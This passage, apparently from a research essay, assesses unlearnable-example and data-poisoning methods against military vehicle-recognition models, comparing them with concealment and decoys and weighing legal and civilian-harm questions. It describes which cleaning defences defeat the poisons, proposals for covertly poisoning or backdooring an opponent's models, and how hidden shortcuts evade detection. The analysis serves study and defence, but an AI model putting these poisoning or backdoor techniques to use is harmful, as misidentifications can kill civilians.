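| None | 94.66% | 90.41% | 76.27% | 63.20% |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42% | 23.56% | 3.95% | 28.64% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.03% | 52.16% | 1.21% | 58.64% |
| Provably unlearnable | 10.62% | 23.60% | 2.62% | 56.23% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.13% | 1.10% | 4.45% |

For some methods on CIFAR-100, low-pass filtering brought accuracy to within 7 points of the clean result. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on images with error-minimizing noise was still useless after the images were filtered. Cai and colleagues' statement that the effectiveness of existing methods "collapses under low-pass filtering" therefore holds for only some of these results.

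FUSE trains a small network to generate the noise and removes a random band of frequencies at each step, so that the rest must mislead the classifier by itself. A second term in its loss rewards noise that spreads its energy widely across the frequencies. A third trains the low-frequency part of the altered image to produce the same predictions as the high-frequency part, which is normally more misleading. The random removal matters most, since accuracy after filtering rose from 10.13% to 57.35% without it.

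FUSE withstood every cleaning method its inventors tested except the harshest compression, which restored accuracy to 54.56% when combined with the filter. But those methods all predate FUSE, so their designers could not have adapted them to it.

### What a certificate covers

The guarantee from Wang and colleagues sets an upper limit on how accurately a network trained on the altered images can classify clean test images. It covers networks whose weights are close to those of a surrogate, which is a network the attacker has trained on the altered images. The attacker adds Gaussian noise of size σ to the surrogate's weights many times and records the accuracy of each copy.

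Suppose the trainer's network also has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in its weights, centred at most a distance η from the surrogate. With probability at least q, its accuracy is no higher than the level that a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ) of the surrogate's copies do not exceed, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For q = 90% and η = σ, that share is 98.9%, so the limit is the accuracy that 98.9% of the copies do not exceed.

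The certificate assumes that the trainer uses the same type of network as the surrogate and ends up with similar weights. Different starting weights, a pretrained network or a filter can all lead to weights far outside the certified region. The 56.23% in the table is therefore consistent with the certificate, and it shows that the guarantee hardly applies to a trainer who cleans the images first. An army could rely on the guarantee even less, because the calculation uses the exact pixel values on which the network trains.

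### Which responses would remove paint

Nobody has tested these countermeasures on a large physical mark used to make images unlearnable, but how they work gives a fair idea of what would happen.

| Response | What it takes away | Probable effect on a large painted mark |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy compression or low-pass filter | Faint and fine detail | Leaves it, if the vehicle itself is still recognizable |
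| Greyscale | Differences of colour | Removes it only if it matches the paint around it in brightness |
| Adversarial training | Reliance on changes of a few brightness steps | Leaves it |
| D-VAE | Detail that a short code cannot hold, and patterns tied to a class | Mostly leaves it |
| Orthogonal projection | Patterns in fixed pixel positions | Weak, because the mark moves around the frame |
| CutMix, cropping or masking | Whole areas of the picture | Removes it in the images where they cover it |
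| Iterative filtering | Whole images that the network learns quickly | Can catch it, whatever its size |
| Pretraining | Nothing, but the network already knows similar objects | Probably helps |

The countermeasures that work best against digital noise rely on the noise being faint. A filter strong enough to blur away a stripe the width of a turret would also blur away the turret. OPS, the only older method tested that makes a strong change to a small area, gives some support for this. Adversarial training failed completely against it, while CutMix raised accuracy to 76.40% and Cutout to 61.68%, presumably because both often cover the altered pixel.

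Once a person or a patch detector has found a physical mark, however, the trainer can mask it in every image and train on the rest of the vehicle. This is easy if the mark is a badge on a door. To make it harder, an army would have to spread the mark over most of the vehicle, as with ordinary camouflage.

Faint noise, by contrast, may disappear before anyone tries to clean it. Drone video usually goes through lossy compression on its way to the ground, which may remove some of the noise.

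### The trainer moves second

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made a more general argument against tools such as *Fawkes* in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A person who posts an altered photograph cannot later change the alteration in copies that a company has collected, but the company can keep those copies, wait for better methods and train again. The noise has to defeat every method invented while the picture exists, because the trainer needs only one that works. A new network built for other reasons may happen to be unaffected by the old noise, so the trainer may not even have to study the problem. If the tool is public, the trainer can also run it on other photographs and use them to train a network to recognise people despite the noise.

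Huang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both accept the premise, since they assume that the owner cannot modify the images after release. Later results support the conclusion for faint digital noise. Error-minimizing noise dates from 2021, and autoregressive noise and OPS from 2022. By 2024, D-VAE could restore accuracy to between 89% and 92% on images altered with any of them. Someone who had released images with error-minimizing noise in 2021 could not later replace it with BAIT or FUSE. Trainers did not even have to wait for a countermeasure to error-minimizing noise, because adversarial training was already a standard technique when the noise appeared.

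Military imagery fits the argument in one respect, because a state can store footage for decades and many armoured vehicles stay in service that long. If the trainer later finds a way to recover the staged images of type T, all 450 become usable at once. They also add to the clean photographs of T, so any images the army stages afterwards make up a smaller share of the class.

In other respects an army is better placed than a person using *Fawkes*. A person's face stays much the same for years, and a single identification may harm them. An army can repaint its vehicles between seasons, so it can at least change its method for future footage. It need not publish its patterns, although the opponent can photograph them and may capture a vehicle that carries one. A better noise filter will not remove a large mark, so the trainer may also have to wait longer for an automatic remedy.

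The strongest reply is that a delay may be enough. Drone operators need a model that works in the current campaign, and one that can recognize T only two years later may arrive after the fighting has ended or after T has left the front. But the delay lasts only until the trainer notices the problem and applies a remedy. If the remedy already exists, as it does for most faint noise, that could take only days. A mark that nobody has seen before might keep working until the opponent films T without it.

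## Military proposals compared with hiding

Military writers have proposed poisoning an opponent's training data, but they usually assume the attacker has access to that data. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the most direct case in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point. He wants the United States to corrupt the models that countries such as China and Russia use for reconnaissance and targeting. This would be covert action, which under US law requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead, the Department of Defense would provide technical help, and the work could begin in peacetime.

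Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the opponent's side would give the best chance of success, though recruiting one is also the hardest and riskiest option. He also mentions foreign laboratories, military contractors and data repositories as places where an agent could insert bad data. With that kind of access, an agent could change labels, add poison gradually over a long period or plant a backdoor.

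Conti's article does not cover an attacker who can change only what the cameras see. He mentions camouflage and decoys, but only as support for an operation that has already corrupted the data. He cites no experiments, and he warns planners against claiming that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification", since it may only make errors statistically more likely. His stated goal is "controlled degradation" of the opponent's decisions rather than indiscriminate malfunction, and that control depends on access. An agent who chooses the labels can partly control which mistakes the model makes, whereas an army that stages scenes can't even choose which photographs the trainer keeps.

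*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) comes closer to using physical appearance. This memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, written mainly to help governments defend themselves, describes a poisoned model that works normally until its input includes a pattern that enemy vehicles carry only in wartime, so no peacetime test reveals the fault. But the pattern only triggers a rule that somebody must already have planted in the model. Its best-known example of a physical trigger, a sticker that makes networks misread a stop sign, comes from an experiment on unpoisoned networks. The memorandum includes no tests of its own. Its four main cases concern a chatbot, public datasets, a pro-Russian influence network and a model for drug doses, and none involves military images.

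The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists sensors among the possible targets of an attack on military AI, but it describes poisoning as the injection of malicious data during training.

### An experiment with simulated points

Major Brian Strom ran an experiment for his Marine Corps master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021). He imagined a trainer who builds a vehicle classifier from correctly labelled photographs found online. The attacker can slip altered photographs into that collection, or leave the training alone and change the camouflage or outline of its vehicles, but it uses these physical changes only to fool the finished model.

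Strom then compared how large a change each approach needs. He used simulated points on a plane rather than photographs. The points formed two clusters, and a classifier separated them with a straight line based on the clusters' averages and spread. An attacker can make the classifier get a chosen point wrong either by pushing that point across the line or by moving one training point far enough to shift the line past the chosen point. Over 10,000 trials, the training point had to move, on average, 164.9 times as far as the chosen point. A large gap is expected, because one point among many has little effect on a cluster's average. The poisoned classifiers were 77.5% as accurate as before, so one that had been right 90% of the time would have fallen to about 70%.

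The exact ratio is weak evidence about photographs and neural networks. Strom also assumed an attacker who knew both the classifier and the training data. He reports that an attacker who knew only the distribution the data came from was at a considerable disadvantage, and an army guessing at an opponent's footage would know even less.

For an army that can change how its vehicles look, the thesis raises the alternative of fooling the finished model, which requires no control over any of the training images. Strom notes that ordinary military deception, such as covering a tank in foliage, greatly changes what a camera sees, and he asks for research into how well it works against machine vision.

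### Keeping the vehicle out of the picture

A model learns about as little from an unlearnable image as from a missing one, so staging is worthwhile only if it works better than ordinary concealment. Neither method is perfect, since drones will film some vehicles despite nets and woods, and a network will learn something about a vehicle even from staged photographs.

The digital experiments allow a rough comparison between staging and concealment. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise, the altered images kept about 12% of their training value. If the 450 staged photographs of type T, the invented vehicle, kept the same share, they would be worth about 53 ordinary ones. To work equally well, concealment would have to prevent about 88% of those photographs. If it prevented fewer, staging would leave the trainer with less to learn from. This estimate favors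 staging because it relies on noise added directly to image files, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for paint.

Concealment also protects the vehicle. To get staged photographs into the training set, the army has to let drones find its vehicles, and an opponent that can film a tank can often shell it too. Staging makes more sense for sightings that the army can't prevent, such as vehicles on a public road in peacetime. An army could hide its vehicles where possible and mark them in case hiding fails, but a mark bold enough for a network to learn easily may also help a human observer spot the vehicle.

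### Decoys and loss of trust

Decoys have a much longer record. According to Breaking Defense, inflatable tanks in the Second World War looked real enough in photographs to help convince Hitler that the D-Day landings were a feint. In 1999 Serbian troops added pans of warm water to their decoys to fool NATO's infrared sensors.

A decoy is meant to mislead the people and machines observing the battlefield now. A few convincing decoys in the right place may be enough, whereas staging has to cover most of the images of a class. A missile spent on a decoy is lost even if the opponent later retrains its model. But if the trainer discovers the decoys, it can correct the labels and use the same pictures to teach a model to tell a decoy from a tank.

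*The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a report on lessons from Ukraine, defines deception as misleading an enemy into actions that serve one's own goals. By that definition, making a model less accurate succeeds as deception only if the opponent either uses the model and misses vehicles or gives it up. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), another Lieber Institute article, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik lists making an opponent lose faith in a system as one reason to attack it. Conti hopes that mistrust will push an opponent back to slower human decisions, and Hershkovitz warns that suspicion alone can make leaders overrule or abandon their AI tools.

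If the military proposals are right, strange markings might help an army by making the opponent doubt its model, even if they had no effect on the model itself. But none of the proposals gives evidence of how a military developer would react, and a suspicious developer might simply collect new test footage. An army also can't easily spread doubt about a model while secretly damaging it, because a hidden shortcut does the most damage while the opponent trusts the model, and doubt gives the opponent a reason to look for the shortcut.

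### Appearances saved for wartime

Armed forces already keep some characteristics of their equipment secret until they need them. *JP 3-85* is the US military's joint doctrine for the electromagnetic spectrum, dated May 2020 according to Army Times' *Changes to electronic warfare document impacts all US service branches* (2020). It defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and procedures that are useful if opposing commanders don't know about them, or misunderstand them, before their first use. Opponents who learned of them in advance could exploit or neutralize them. For example, a radar crew might never transmit certain signals in peacetime, so nobody can record them.

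The visual equivalent would be screens, covers or paint that a vehicle carries for the first time in war, so that the opponent's training set contains no pictures of the vehicle with them. In staged scenes, the vehicle instead carries a mark while the opponent is collecting images and loses it afterwards. In principle, removing the mark can be a smaller change in appearance, because the network is supposed to have learned the mark in place of the vehicle. New screens, covers or paint have to change the vehicle enough to confuse a network that has learned what it looks like.

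Patel and colleagues' traffic-light classifier lost about a third of its accuracy in a new town just because the town was unfamiliar, until they retrained it on ordinary images from there. New screens on a vehicle change less of the scene than a new town does, so they would probably cause a smaller drop, but the remedy would be the same.

US doctrine also covers this kind of response. *JP 3-85* defines electromagnetic warfare reprogramming as altering systems or tactics after confirmed changes in equipment, tactics or the electromagnetic environment. For an image model, that means filming the new appearance, labelling the footage and retraining. Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy for a poisoned model. He adds that discovering the poisoning could take months with satellite imagery, because it is hard to check the classifier's output on the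 ground.

The next table compares the four methods. Its entries are judgements based on how each method works, since no study has compared them directly. Conti calls poisoning cheap, but he gives no figures and has covert access to data in mind, so his claim is not evidence of what staging costs.

| Method | Coverage needed | Main cost | What human analysts see | Once the trainer notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
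| Concealment | Most sightings, though each success helps | Nets, cover and restricted movement | Little or nothing | The trainer has to find the vehicles and still lacks the pictures |
| Decoys | A few convincing ones in the right places | Building, placing and moving them | A vehicle that appears real | The pictures help to train a model that recognizes decoys |
| Reserved appearance | Nearly every sighting before its first use | Secrecy, and troops who can't train openly with it | An ordinary vehicle, then an unfamiliar one | New footage and retraining |
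| Staged unlearnable scenes | Nearly every image of the class | Marking and repainting vehicles, and letting the opponent film them | A marked vehicle, unless the mark resembles normal paint | New footage and retraining, with the old pictures masked or discarded |

Staging requires about as much control as a reserved appearance and exposes the vehicles more. It might lower the model's performance below the clean-only baseline, which concealment cannot do, but no physical experiment has shown this. Concealment is also the only method in the table that gives the trainer no new pictures if discovered.

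### When a ruse becomes an attack

Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys as long as they break no other rule of the law of armed conflict. Kwik (2024) argues in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that countermeasures against military AI are generally lawful ruses, like smoke that blinds a laser-guided bomb. He uses "random drop" for an attempt to lower a model's accuracy regardless of which errors follow, a category that includes availability poisoning.

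It is harder to say whether spoiling a model can itself count as an attack in the legal sense. If it does, the army must direct the resulting violence at military targets, take precautions, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Painting a vehicle is not violent, but lawyers increasingly look at an action's effects. Kwik would ask whether the army could foresee the violence. An army that poisons a model usually can't, because it doesn't know when, where or how the opponent will use the model. The answer could change if the army knew that the model controlled guns protecting convoys in a city, because it could then expect some of the errors to hit civilians.

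If the poisoning does not count as an attack, the army must still take constant care to spare civilians, and it may not go ahead when a massacre is the obvious result. It doesn't have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Because the opponent is the side that fires, it remains responsible for checking its weapons. Fielding a badly poisoned system could amount to an indiscriminate attack. Kwik limits the opponent's responsibility to faults it could foresee and identify.

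A well-hidden shortcut could therefore leave a gap in responsibility, because the army could not foresee the deaths and the opponent could not detect the fault. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by experts, leaves the attacker's duties with the opponent when it is merely foreseeable that interference will make a weapon indiscriminate. Kwik would transfer those duties to the side that interfered, but only if that side could foresee the effect.

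A model that has failed to learn T might also label it a civilian truck. The treaty forbids perfidy, which includes harming an enemy after winning its trust by posing as a civilian. Kwik leans towards the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, so a false label inside a machine would not be enough. He thinks the case for calling it perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of that label. The case would be weaker if the army neither intended nor knew that the model would give that label.

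### Errors that fall on civilians

Conti recognizes the danger and suggests applying the principles of the law of armed conflict even where they are not binding. Under this proposal, planners would corrupt only military models, avoid systems that support civilian infrastructure, and design the triggers of poisoned models to work only in clearly defined military situations.

The choice of model offers limited protection, because the military model is the one used to decide whether a truck is a target. Triggers could limit the harm better, but they are a feature of backdoor attacks. Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general, so errors occur wherever the opponent uses it. Conti also expects that some opponents would keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroyed things, and that they might blame the United States for civilian deaths. His proposals for oversight and prepared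 public messaging would address the blame better than they would prevent the deaths.

The risk to civilians depends on which errors the poisoning causes. If vehicles behave like the birds in the single-class tests, making T unlearnable would mostly cause the opponent's model to miss T and rarely to mistake other things for it, which is less dangerous than a general loss of accuracy. In the TNO study, detectors trained on false labels learned to report civilian cars as military trucks, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

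Even missed vehicles can put civilians at risk indirectly. A detector reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold, and an opponent that knows it is missing vehicles may lower that threshold. The detector will then find more vehicles but also raise more false alarms. If a network relied on a painted mark as heavily as Zhu and colleagues' networks relied on digital noise, it could also report a farm truck with a similar mark as a military vehicle.

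Older forms of deception also endanger civilians. Kwik recalls that false British intelligence reports in the Second World War led Germany to bomb residential areas by mistake. But an army can place a decoy away from houses, while it cannot control where an opponent's spoiled model makes errors.
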